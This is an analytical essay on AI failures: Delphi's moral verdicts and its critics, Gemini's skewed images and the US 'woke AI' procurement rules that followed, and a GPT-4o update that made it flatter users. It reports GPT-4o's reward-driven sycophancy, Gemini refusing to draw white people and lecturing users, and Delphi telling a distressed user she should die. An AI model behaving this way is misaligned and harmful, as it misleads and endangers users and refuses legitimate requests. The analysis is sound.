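Users dictated many of Tay's worst posts, but Delphi generated its verdicts itself, and in testing, crowdworkers had accepted more than nine in ten of them. People still condemned it, partly because their questions were very different from those in the tests. Some critics also thought a machine should not issue moral verdicts at all, however often people agree with it.

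### How Delphi worked

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements they assembled from existing datasets. About 1.5 million came from one dataset, Social Chemistry, which pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". They also included a much smaller set of social media posts, labelled as offensive or not, to counter prejudice in the model.

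Many of the situations Delphi was trained on came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The AI Incident Database describes Delphi as trained on Reddit threads, which is misleading because the researchers used the situations but not the replies, and crowdworkers supplied the verdicts. According to The Verge, the crowdworkers were told to answer based on what they thought were the moral norms of the US.

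Delphi builds on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers had already trained T5 to answer common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on facts. For example, you can't judge whether you may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin without knowing what would happen to the child.

Delphi answered in two main ways. It classed actions that users described, such as "ignoring a phone call", as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and added a short phrase like "it's rude". It agreed or disagreed with statements, such as "we should not pay women and men equally" ("No, we should"). The researchers reversed many of the rules of thumb to give Delphi enough false statements to reject. One reversed rule was that protecting people's feelings is rude.

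Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. A philosopher would ask a variety of people to judge many moral situations, then look for common patterns in their answers. Rawls never tried it, and it would hardly have been practical then. A language model can now find such patterns in over a million judgements, but it stores them as billions of numbers that a philosopher can't read.

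The researchers had two reasons for starting from judgements instead of rules. Moral rules often conflict, for example when a lie would spare a loved one's feelings, and computers are bad at deciding which rule should give way. Learning from many people's judgements also reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, though they admitted some value-laden choices were inevitable.

### What the tests measured

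In their main test, Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 1,000 random examples from a part of the Norm Bank they had kept out of training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and a majority accepted 92.8% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the same kind of test, and its successor GPT-4 scored 79.5%.

This comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on judgements from the same collection, while GPT-4 saw no examples at all. When the researchers gave GPT-3 some examples first, its score rose to 82.8%, and GPT-4 might have improved too. Accepting an answer as plausible is also easier than arriving at it independently. So the result is good evidence that Delphi could predict the kind of verdict it was trained on, but weak evidence that it would give better moral advice than GPT-4.

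We also don't know exactly whom Delphi agreed with. Jiang and colleagues described the annotators as mostly educated, white and American, but they took this description from the papers behind the original datasets and collected no demographic information about the crowdworkers who marked the test. Delphi was less reliable about other cultures. It correctly predicted that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where people consider it unclean.

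Delphi handled context well by the standards of the time. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 such situations with varying amounts of detail. When an added detail changed the crowdworkers' verdict, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the same amount.

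The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3%, or about 105 statements. The rate was highest for groups defined by wealth or class, at about 6%.

When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 statements. This suggests that some of the original errors came from ambiguous wording, since saying that poor people "have" a right can also mean that they have it in practice.

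Delphi made no errors about sexual orientation or gender in this test. But the public website's tool for comparing two situations had rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. A test limited to questions about rights can't detect that prejudice, so Delphi could have a low error rate and still give the answers that made it notorious.

### What the public asked

*Delphi* (2021), the paper released with the website, reported more than four million queries in its July 2022 revision. If these had resembled the main test set, a 7.2% rate of disagreement would have produced 288,000 disputed verdicts. Most would have been too dull to share, since the Norm Bank mostly covers matters like ignoring phone calls or skipping work. But if only one in a thousand of the disputed verdicts had been outrageous, there would still have been 288 of them, enough to cause a scandal.

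The public's queries were harder than the test set. GeekWire reported that people agreed with Delphi a little over 80% of the time in public use, which would imply nearly 800,000 disputed verdicts among four million. The Norm Bank mostly contains situations that people might really face. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that it had too few examples in which a terrible act serves an attractive goal, such as committing genocide if it creates jobs. People rarely ask advice columns such questions, but visitors to a website that will judge anything have an obvious reason to try them.

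Many visitors also asked about identity. The researchers later chose 78,131 public queries for retraining, including about 16,000 on race and 13,000 on gender. Because they selected these by keyword, we can't infer what share of all visitors asked about race or gender, but there were far too many such queries to dismiss as the work of a few trolls.

### How small changes in wording changed the verdict

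Visitors soon discovered they could reverse a verdict by adding a few words. The Verge found that Delphi condemned drunk driving but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". It accepted eating babies if the user was "really, really hungry". It also called a harmless activity like making pancakes rude if the user added "without apologizing".

These failures came from the same sensitivity to wording that let Delphi distinguish saving a child from pleasing one. In training, phrases about preventing harm or making people happy presumably tended to accompany approval, so Delphi learned to give them weight. But it had no reliable way to recognise that nobody's happiness could justify genocide.

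Delphi's answers could also change with the numbers in a question. Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked whether he should kill one person to save others. Delphi said no when he would save one person, yes when he would save 100, and no again when he would save 101 (Metz, 2021, *Can a machine learn morality?*, New York Times). No moral theory could explain those answers. Carnegie Council found that Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Those two answers are at least consistent, though accepting $15 million is rather indulgent.

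Other reversals may have reflected real differences between people. Delphi rated "having an abortion" as okay and "aborting a baby" as murder. The Verge guessed that the training data linked the second phrase to opposition to abortion. If so, Delphi may have been predicting quite accurately how people who use each phrase would judge the act. A system that matches typical human moral judgement will also reproduce some of its inconsistencies, which look worse when one system gives both answers within a minute.

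In the most worrying example in Metz's article, a software developer asked Delphi whether she should die so she wouldn't burden her friends and family, and it answered that she should. Her question was short and contained no trick, and somebody in real distress could easily have typed it.

### From "says" to "speculates"

Early reactions were mixed. Downes (2021) tried the site three days after its launch and reported in *Ask Delphi* that the answers were generally good, with some poor ones on trickier questions. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* called Delphi an impressive step forward. The philosopher Patricia Churchland was somewhat impressed too, although she got the answer that it was wrong to convict a man of rape on the evidence of a prostitute.

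Other headlines focused on the worst answers, such as IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained To Offer Moral Advice Descends Into Giving Genocide The Okay*. *An 'ethical' AI trained on human morals has turned racist* (Dawson, 2021) made the failure sound like a change for the worse. The word "turned" fits the popular story about Tay, but Delphi did not learn from its visitors, so any prejudice they found was already in the model when the researchers released it.

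The researchers responded by changing how the website presented the answers. At launch, someone who asked whether to have an abortion got the reply "Delphi says: you should." By late November, the site had replaced "says" with "speculates", as Metz noted, and described Delphi as a research prototype for modelling people's moral judgements. A disclaimer warned that its outputs could be offensive and should not be used for advice. Visitors had to tick three boxes accepting the terms before they could ask anything.

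The model also changed, and by version 1.0.4 it had lost some of its most laughable verdicts, including the one against mashing potatoes violently. Carnegie Council still thought the site was risky, because people not trying to expose Delphi's flaws might never notice them and so might trust it more. The same concern applies to disclaimers in general. Delphi's warning was most useful to people who were likely to click past it, since visitors trying to embarrass the model already knew it was unreliable.

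### "Unsafe at any accuracy"

On 7 November 2021, about three weeks after the launch, Talat, Blix and colleagues published a critique of Delphi, *A Word on Machine Ethics*. In a later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they distinguished their argument from the public's complaints about particular answers. They claimed that any model that predicts moral judgements from text is "unsafe at any accuracy". If they are right, Delphi would have deserved criticism even if crowdworkers had accepted all its verdicts.

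Talat and colleagues dispute the makers' claim that Delphi was a descriptive system, one that reports what people believe about ethics. They argue that a model that answers "it's wrong" is making a normative claim, about what people ought to do, whatever its makers intended. They add that diverse judgements are useful for describing a population but a poor basis for a single verdict, because conflicting judgements can't all be correct.

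This argument works well against the website as the researchers launched it, but it is weaker against predicting moral judgments in general. If Delphi's output had been that about 80% of the annotators would probably call an action wrong, it would have been an estimated survey result, which few people would mistake for an instruction. The change from "says" to "speculates" was a step in this direction, but "Delphi speculates: it's wrong" still gives the user a verdict without showing how many people would disagree.

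Talat and colleagues also argue that an average of opinions is no substitute for ethics. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can be very accurate because there is a true weight, which anyone can check, but there is no such check on a majority's moral views. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgements from those places could closely match typical opinion and still be wrong. They use the phrase "populism without democracy" for a system that appeals to a majority without letting anyone take part or object.

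Olson, in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, also argued that a purely empirical model has to "get lucky" with the ethics of its training data. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* pointed out that machine learning needs so much data that some of it will be old and contain moral views people have since abandoned.

These are strong objections to defining right and wrong by typical human judgement, but they don't show that it is useless as a minimum standard. Almost any majority would have rejected Delphi's worst answers, such as its approval of genocide. The problem with those answers was that Delphi failed to match human judgement, and a more accurate model would have been better.

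The remaining objection is about responsibility. Crowdworkers can explain and answer for their own moral judgements, but Delphi combined many such judgements into new verdicts that no crowdworker had made or seen. Talat and colleagues worry that nobody would be accountable for those verdicts, especially if a company built such a model into a larger system where users could not see or challenge them.

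This worry seems overstated for the website itself. It was well known that the Allen Institute had released Delphi, journalists asked its researchers to explain the answers, and the researchers changed the site. It would be much harder to find someone to blame if another company used Delphi's verdicts inside a product. Metz reported that the researchers did hope to build an ethical framework for any online service, robot or vehicle.

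Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that are safe without doing any moral reasoning, and they give the example of a car with a seat belt. The comparison suits many machines, but it fits chatbots badly. A chatbot that answers open questions will sometimes get moral ones, and even a refusal depends on someone's judgement about which subjects are too sensitive. Jiang and colleagues also found uses for Delphi other than giving advice. With a little extra training, it detected hate speech better than the models they compared it with, and it could steer a story-writing program towards kinder plots.

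### The researchers' reply

Liwei Jiang, the paper's first author, told Futurism that Delphi was "not built to give people advice" and that the team wanted to show how far machines were from human moral reasoning. The 2025 paper repeats that Delphi is meant to describe moral judgments and is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. These statements answer the charge that the researchers meant to set up a moral authority, but they are a poor defence of the original website, which presented short, confident verdicts under the name of an oracle.

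The researchers also conceded that judgements alone are not enough. By 1971, Rawls himself had changed his mind and argued that ethics must "work from both ends", using people's judgements to revise principles and principles of justice to overrule prejudiced judgements. Philosophers call this method *reflective equilibrium*. Jiang and colleagues said that Delphi worked only from judgements, and that future systems should add top-down principles.

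That brought them much closer to their critics. Carnegie Council had complained that the 2021 paper dismissed ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic" and ignored two decades of work on why neither approach is sufficient alone. To support combining the two, the 2025 paper cites a book by Colin Allen, who co-wrote that complaint. The team had also gained a philosopher, Regina Rini, which partly answers Talat and colleagues' criticism that the work represented almost only computer scientists' views.

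Adding principles helps with the problem of averages, because a principle of equal rights can overrule a popular prejudice. But the researchers had favoured learning from judgements partly because it limited the influence of their own values, and they lose some of that advantage when they choose the principles. Their reply also leaves accountability mostly unresolved. People who disagree with a principle still need a way to challenge it, and the 2025 paper calls for engagement with people from many cultures without saying how they would get a vote.

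### Repairing Delphi

The researchers tried two repairs. For Delphi+, they used the 78,131 public queries they had selected, including some Delphi had got wrong, such as the question about Black people walking towards you at night. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new model on the Norm Bank and the resulting examples, of which there were about 200,000.

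Delphi+ had an error rate of 0.7% on the human-rights test, compared with Delphi's 1.3%. With the "should" wording, errors fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. The public's attempts to embarrass Delphi had therefore helped to improve it. However, the annotators saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, which may have made them too willing to accept it. The new examples were also still crowdsourced, so a prejudice that most annotators shared could survive, even though the researchers' principles influenced which questions they asked.

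The other repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit moral rules. It rewords the user's sentence in several ways and splits it into parts. For example, it splits "mass genocide for greater good" into "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi judges each version and each part. A separate program infers likely consequences, such as people being killed, and checks them against ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. The system then looks for contradictions among these judgements and selects which ones to discard.

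It does this by maximising a score:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgement i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that judgement. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the system discards at least one of the two. Delphi's judgements of the whole sentence and its rewordings have a weight of 3, while its judgements of the parts and the judgements from Gert's rules have a weight of 1. The majority of the remaining judgements decides the verdict.

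Suppose Delphi approves of a sentence about genocide but condemns two rewordings of it and the phrase "mass genocide". The rule against killing adds a fourth condemnation, and the approval contradicts all four. Keeping every judgement scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Discarding the approval loses 3 points but gains 4 by resolving the contradictions, which gives 12, the highest possible score. The remaining judgements are all negative, so the system condemns the sentence.

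The rules can also be overridden. If Delphi had approved of both rewordings as well, discarding the two remaining condemnations would score 9 + 6 = 15, and discarding the three approvals would score only 2 + 6 = 8. The system would then approve of genocide despite having a rule against killing. This outcome is less likely in practice because one principle can produce several judgements, but the rules still don't guarantee a condemnation.

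The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries that the public had used to expose Delphi's errors, and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. If these are percentage points, the hybrid would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 35% of queries were like the morally charged ones. A developer might still prefer it, because a few more mistakes about phone calls would do far less damage than one more endorsement of genocide. The hybrid also records which judgements it kept and discarded, so critics can see which rule they disagree with.

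### Agreement and moral authority

Delphi's presentation probably made its mistakes more damaging. Carnegie Council reported that the Allen Institute had initially billed it as a "moral machine". In its December newsletter, the institute still presented it as able to suggest moral judgements about any situation a user describes (AI2, 2021). Approving of genocide was therefore a failure at Delphi's central task, whereas an absurd answer from a chatbot built for small talk is embarrassing but doesn't contradict its purpose.

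Brett Karlan, who co-wrote the Carnegie Council article, told Futurism that people who knew little about AI would see "Delphi says X" and think it had moral authority. He offered no evidence of how many visitors took it that way, and those who shared the worst answers clearly did not. But the risk he described would be real even if only one person believed Delphi's answer about being a burden.

A high rate of agreement is also a poor reason to defer to a system on hard cases. If Delphi agrees with most people that helping a friend is good, the user has learned nothing. Users need help when people disagree or the situation is unusual, and Delphi's record on ordinary situations is weak evidence about those cases. Churchland noted that a human ethicist would ask for more information before answering questions like hers. Delphi could not ask for more information or give reasons that a user could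 check, so its verdict on a hard case was little more than a prediction of how some American crowdworkers would have answered.

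## Why did Gemini's image generator cause a scandal?

Almost nobody defended Delphi's approval of genocide or the pictures of Black Vikings and Nazis that Google's Gemini app produced in February 2024. But people disagreed, largely along political lines, about why Gemini had produced the pictures. More than two years later, the US government was still writing rules that stemmed partly from that disagreement.

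### The fault Google was trying to avoid

Critics had faulted earlier image generators from companies like OpenAI for the opposite bias, showing mostly white people in professional roles and Black people in stereotypical ones, according to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024).

An image generator can overrepresent a majority group even if its training pictures are a fair sample of reality. Suppose 70% of the doctors in those pictures are white, and a user asks for "a doctor" without mentioning ethnicity. A generator that sampled in proportion to the pictures would draw a white doctor 70% of the time, but one that favours the most typical image could draw a white doctor nearly every time. The skew is worse if the training pictures already contain too many white doctors.

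Google's remedy was to make Gemini vary the people it drew. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google designed its image generation "to reflect our global user base" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). As an example, Raghavan said that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

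### How the remedy failed

Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Instead, Gemini drew the American Founding Fathers as people of colour.

The refusals were a separate fault, which Raghavan said had developed over time. Fox News reporters encountered them before Google paused the feature. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described several tests in which Gemini refused to show a white person on the grounds that such a picture "reinforces harmful stereotypes". Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group.

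The two faults looked much worse together. Someone who had just received an image of a Black Founding Father might ask for a white man as a test, and get a short lecture on inclusiveness. That user could reasonably suspect a policy rather than two bugs.

It is less clear how Google tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew. The feature combined a chatbot with a separate image model, Imagen 2. Google could have trained the image model further, or it could have had the chatbot add words about ethnicity or gender to each request, without telling the user, before passing it on. Raghavan's explanation is compatible with both methods. Semafor attributed the problem to fine-tuning and to the software guardrails on top of the underlying models, which doesn't settle the question either.

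One user quoted by Morris found that asking for more historically accurate Founding Fathers made the pictures less accurate. Hidden rewriting of prompts would explain this, since an instruction to vary the people shown would apply again to every new request, but one user's experience is weak evidence. A developer can delete a bad instruction within hours, yet Google took six months to bring back images of people. That delay counts against the explanation, though Google may have spent most of it on testing.

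### Why anyone could reproduce it

Only a small share of Gemini's images may well have been wrong, since most people presumably don't ask for popes or Vikings. But when people did ask for them, Gemini seems to have failed very often.

Suppose 1% of requests were for historical people of this kind and Gemini got 90% of them wrong. The overall failure rate would be 0.9%, but someone who saw a screenshot and tried the same prompt three times would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of getting at least one wrong picture. If the same number of failures were spread randomly across all requests, three tries would produce at least one only 2.7% of the time.

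The scandal was hard to contain because sceptics could test Gemini for themselves. Some people made a game of it, and one of the posts that Morris collected challenged readers to get a picture of a Caucasian man, which its author had not yet managed. By contrast, when people complained about AI Overviews three months later, Google could answer some of the complaints by pointing out that many screenshots were fake.

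All this evidence is anecdotal. People who asked for a Viking and got a plausible one had no reason to post it, so the true failure rate on such prompts could be well below 90%. Even at 50%, the failure would have been easy to reproduce, since three tries would produce it at least once seven times out of eight.

*Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes Google's co-founder on the state of the repairs in early March, when he said Gemini should be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. If he meant that the failure rate had fallen by 80%, a prompt that used to fail 90% of the time would now fail 18% of the time. Three tries would still expose the fault about 45% of the time, so Google could have faced nearly the same scandal even after this improvement.

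### From the pause to the return

Users noticed problems soon after the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024), but the images did not spread widely until about 21 February. A former Google engineer wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, and Elon Musk called the system racist and "woke". The next day, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

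In his apology on 23 February, Raghavan declined to promise that Gemini would not "occasionally generate embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results", and promised only that Google would act whenever it found a problem. This was honest, and any developer with millions of users would have to admit the same. But it did not answer this complaint well, because people were angry about a result they could get almost every time they tried.

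Gemini's text answers also drew attention. Semafor reported that it had equated Musk's influence with Hitler's. When asked whether paedophilia is wrong, it called the issue "multifaceted", according to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. That answer contradicts most people's moral judgement, whatever their politics. It may have come from the same excessive caution as the refusals, with the model avoiding judging anything that looked sensitive.

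Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He announced structural changes, new product guidelines and more testing before launches. Fortune (2024) took the memo as an admission that Google had openly favoured ethnic minorities, though Pichai did not say whom the bias favoured or what caused it.

Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported the feature's return on 28 August. It came with a new image model, Imagen 3, and Google offered it first to paying subscribers, in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google said it had improved its test sets and had people attack the system before release. It also ruled out pictures of minors and photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, and warned again that "not every image Gemini creates will be perfect".

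### Did the scandal cost Alphabet $90 billion?

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5% on Monday 26 February. Greek Reporter (2024) called it their second-steepest daily fall in a year and put the loss at about $90 billion. Other estimates range from $70 billion to nearly $97 billion, partly because they cover different periods. Fox Business gave the highest in *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, using Dow Jones data to calculate that Alphabet had lost 5.4% of its value since the pause.

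Over the same period, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 0.6%. If Alphabet had fallen only that much, it would have lost about $11 billion, roughly $86 billion less than it did. Economists often use this kind of subtraction to estimate the effect of a piece of news, but it removes only the general movement of the market. The $86 billion also includes the effect of everything else investors learned or feared about Alphabet that week.

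Investors already had a larger fear about Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) reported that all they cared about was whether the company could get AI right. An investor might have sold because Gemini's images were offensive, because they made Google look incompetent, or because of doubts about its AI strategy that had nothing to do with the images. The timing does little to separate these reasons. The largest fall came two trading days after the pause, when the images were old news but the argument about Gemini was still growing. The scandal probably contributed to the loss, but nobody can tell from the stock price how much.

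### Political bias or bad testing?

Many conservatives thought the images revealed Google's politics. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology blog Stratechery, blamed the company's culture and called for Pichai to resign. The best evidence for this view is that nearly all the reported errors ran in one direction. A random fault would also have turned some Black historical figures white. Brin conceded that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases". He said this was unintentional and that deep testing of other companies' models, including Musk's Grok, would produce similar answers.

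A more recent test gives Brin some support. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) summarised a Washington Post analysis of chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never gave the right-leaning side alone. These figures depend heavily on which issues the testers choose and which arguments they label as left-wing, but they suggest that a political lean can appear in models from companies with different cultures.

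Deliberate political design is still a bad explanation for the images themselves, because nobody who wanted to promote diversity would have asked for Black Nazis. Semafor's reporter concluded that no one at Google had set out to produce such images, and that a good-faith attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong for technical reasons. Brin likewise blamed a lack of thorough testing.

This account is convenient for Google, and it doesn't explain why testing missed a fault that was so easy to find. Americans are likely to ask for pictures of the Founding Fathers, and a team that worried about too much variety as much as too little would probably have found the fault quickly. The two explanations are compatible, since Google's staff may have made the correction in good faith and then tested it mainly for the kind of error that they, or their earlier critics, cared about.

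Accuracy and representation conflict for some requests, but that can't excuse the pictures that caused the scandal. A generator asked for "a doctor" has to follow some distribution, whether that of doctors in the user's country, doctors worldwide or an even mix, and statistics can't determine which is right. What the Founding Fathers looked like, however, is a matter of historical record. The conflict is more of a problem for requests in between, such as a crowd in a nineteenth-century port, where an all-white picture might be slightly wrong and an evenly mixed one very wrong.

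### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a major model that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connected the example to Gemini and to Meta's Imagine tool. Trump treated the political explanation as settled and blamed training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

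The order allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to put historical accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

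The order's binding rules cover language models, although its leading example is about pictures. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, guidance issued that December, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to apply its documentation requirements to image tools "where practicable".

The guidance uses much drier language than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the guidance uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, help for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of tests that compare answers to paired political prompts. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing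 policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless his office extends it.

Neither document sets an acceptable failure rate, which caused trouble when the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, tried to write the principles into contracts. Its March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance. The June draft removed that qualification and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Taken literally, the June wording would have put a contractor in breach after a single bad answer. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, objected that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, as 商傳媒 reported.

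The GSA largely backed down. Its final clause, dated 28 September according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the GSA had also dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this could mean "very different things to different people". She feared that officials might use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked.

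The Pentagon took a firmer line. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that its head of contracting policy told buyers in a memo of 20 October that compliance with the order and Vought's guidance was mandatory. The memo came with model contract terms that buyers can adapt. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules. A single output can therefore start a formal process, but vendors have a chance to fix the problem before the department punishes them, which is a more sensible way to treat rare failures than requiring perfection.

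### When the public disagrees about what a failure is

In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Genevieve Smith (2026), a critic of the administration, argues that the order's idea of neutrality is itself ideological. She says it treats any attempt to reduce discrimination as interference with the truth. She points to a healthcare algorithm that, by her account, assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients. Her objection is strongest where a model's uncorrected output is unfair or inaccurate. It does not justify Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers, which were inaccurate because of a correction for bias.

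Both sides could agree that those pictures were wrong and still disagree about what Gemini should draw when someone asks for a doctor. The failure rate is hard to define because it depends on whose judgement is used. Suppose a third of users object to pictures that deliberately depart from the profession's actual demographics, and another third object to pictures that reproduce them. Either default would be unacceptable to a third of users, and better testing would not help. Typical human moral judgement would also offer little guidance, since most users share neither objection.

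It is unclear how closely these divisions follow party lines among ordinary users, because most recorded reactions come from commentators, executives and politicians. A developer who fixes one group's complaint can bring back the other's. When Krawczyk promised to correct the historical images, he added that Gemini would keep reflecting a global user base in response to open-ended prompts.

Google could have told users that Gemini varies the people it draws and let them turn this off. Some people would still have disliked the default, but they could have changed it and would have had less reason to suspect a hidden agenda. The 2025 order permits judgements that users can readily see, which could include this approach.

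## When was the failure not rare at all?

Three failures at OpenAI and xAI in 2025 and early 2026 are hard to blame on unusual requests. Google could at least offer that defence for Gemini's pictures, since most users probably never asked for a Viking. At OpenAI, an update made GPT-4o flatter people in ordinary conversations. At xAI, a set of instructions led Grok to post antisemitic messages, and Grok's image tool undressed people in photographs whenever someone asked. The outputs that people shared were good evidence of a fault in the system, even where they were more extreme than what most users saw.

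### Telling a pattern from an exception

A screenshot can't show how often a system fails. A failure is more likely to be common if strangers can reproduce it, if it began when the developer changed something, or if it follows from a choice about the product.

Reproducing a failure is usually the strongest evidence that it is systematic. Suppose a prompt fails half the time if the fault is systematic, and once in 1,000 tries if the original screenshot was a fluke. If a stranger tries the prompt once and gets the same failure, that result is 500 times as likely if the fault is systematic. The evidence is weaker if many people tried the prompt, because those who got a normal answer had little reason to post it, as with Gemini's Vikings.

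Timing helps identify systematic failures because an update reaches many users at once. But a failure can be systematic without following an update, as with Delphi, whose answers were prejudiced from the day of its release. A sudden increase in bad outputs may also come from users, because a fad can multiply the bad outputs of an unchanged model.

Product choice is the hardest of the three to judge because, with hindsight, almost any failure can be traced to some choice, such as letting Tay repeat what strangers dictated. Asking about product choice is most useful when you would expect the choice to cause the same failure for many users, as with an instruction to copy the tone of whatever post the chatbot is answering.

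### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, but users noticed and complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who posed as someone with a dangerous illness and asked for affirmations celebrating its symptoms, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI spent two days watching feedback, decided on Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists looking into the problem had already contacted him.

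The user who feigned an illness was testing ChatGPT, so that reply could have been an isolated failure elicited by the test. The timing of the complaints is better evidence that the failure was common, because they came within days of an update that OpenAI had not publicised. OpenAI also conceded in its first account that GPT-4o had "skewed towards" replies that were too supportive and insincere, which describes how the model usually behaved.

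The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made things worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

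OpenAI's tests were badly suited to catching the model's flattery. Before the release, the company ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The new model did well. The update had trained it partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in the test.

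OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but flattery can also harm well-meaning ones. OpenAI therefore had only the unease of a few expert testers to weigh against the approval of users in the trial. It sided with the users and later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

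A small change in how a model usually replies can also make extreme replies much more common. Suppose that the agreeableness of replies follows a normal distribution, and that only replies more than three standard deviations above the old average are dangerous. Before the update, 0.13% of replies would be dangerous. If the update raised the average by one standard deviation, 2.3% would be, or about 17 times as many. The real shift is unknown, but a shocking screenshot can result from a change that affected every user, even if most of them saw nothing as extreme.

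OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which makes the flattery harder to dismiss as an annoyance. Families later sued the company over other ChatGPT conversations.

### Grok's instructions

Grok's unprompted replies about "white genocide" in May 2025 had already pointed to a systematic fault. The July episode began with two changes. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed the second change, an update to the surrounding code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that restored some discarded instructions.

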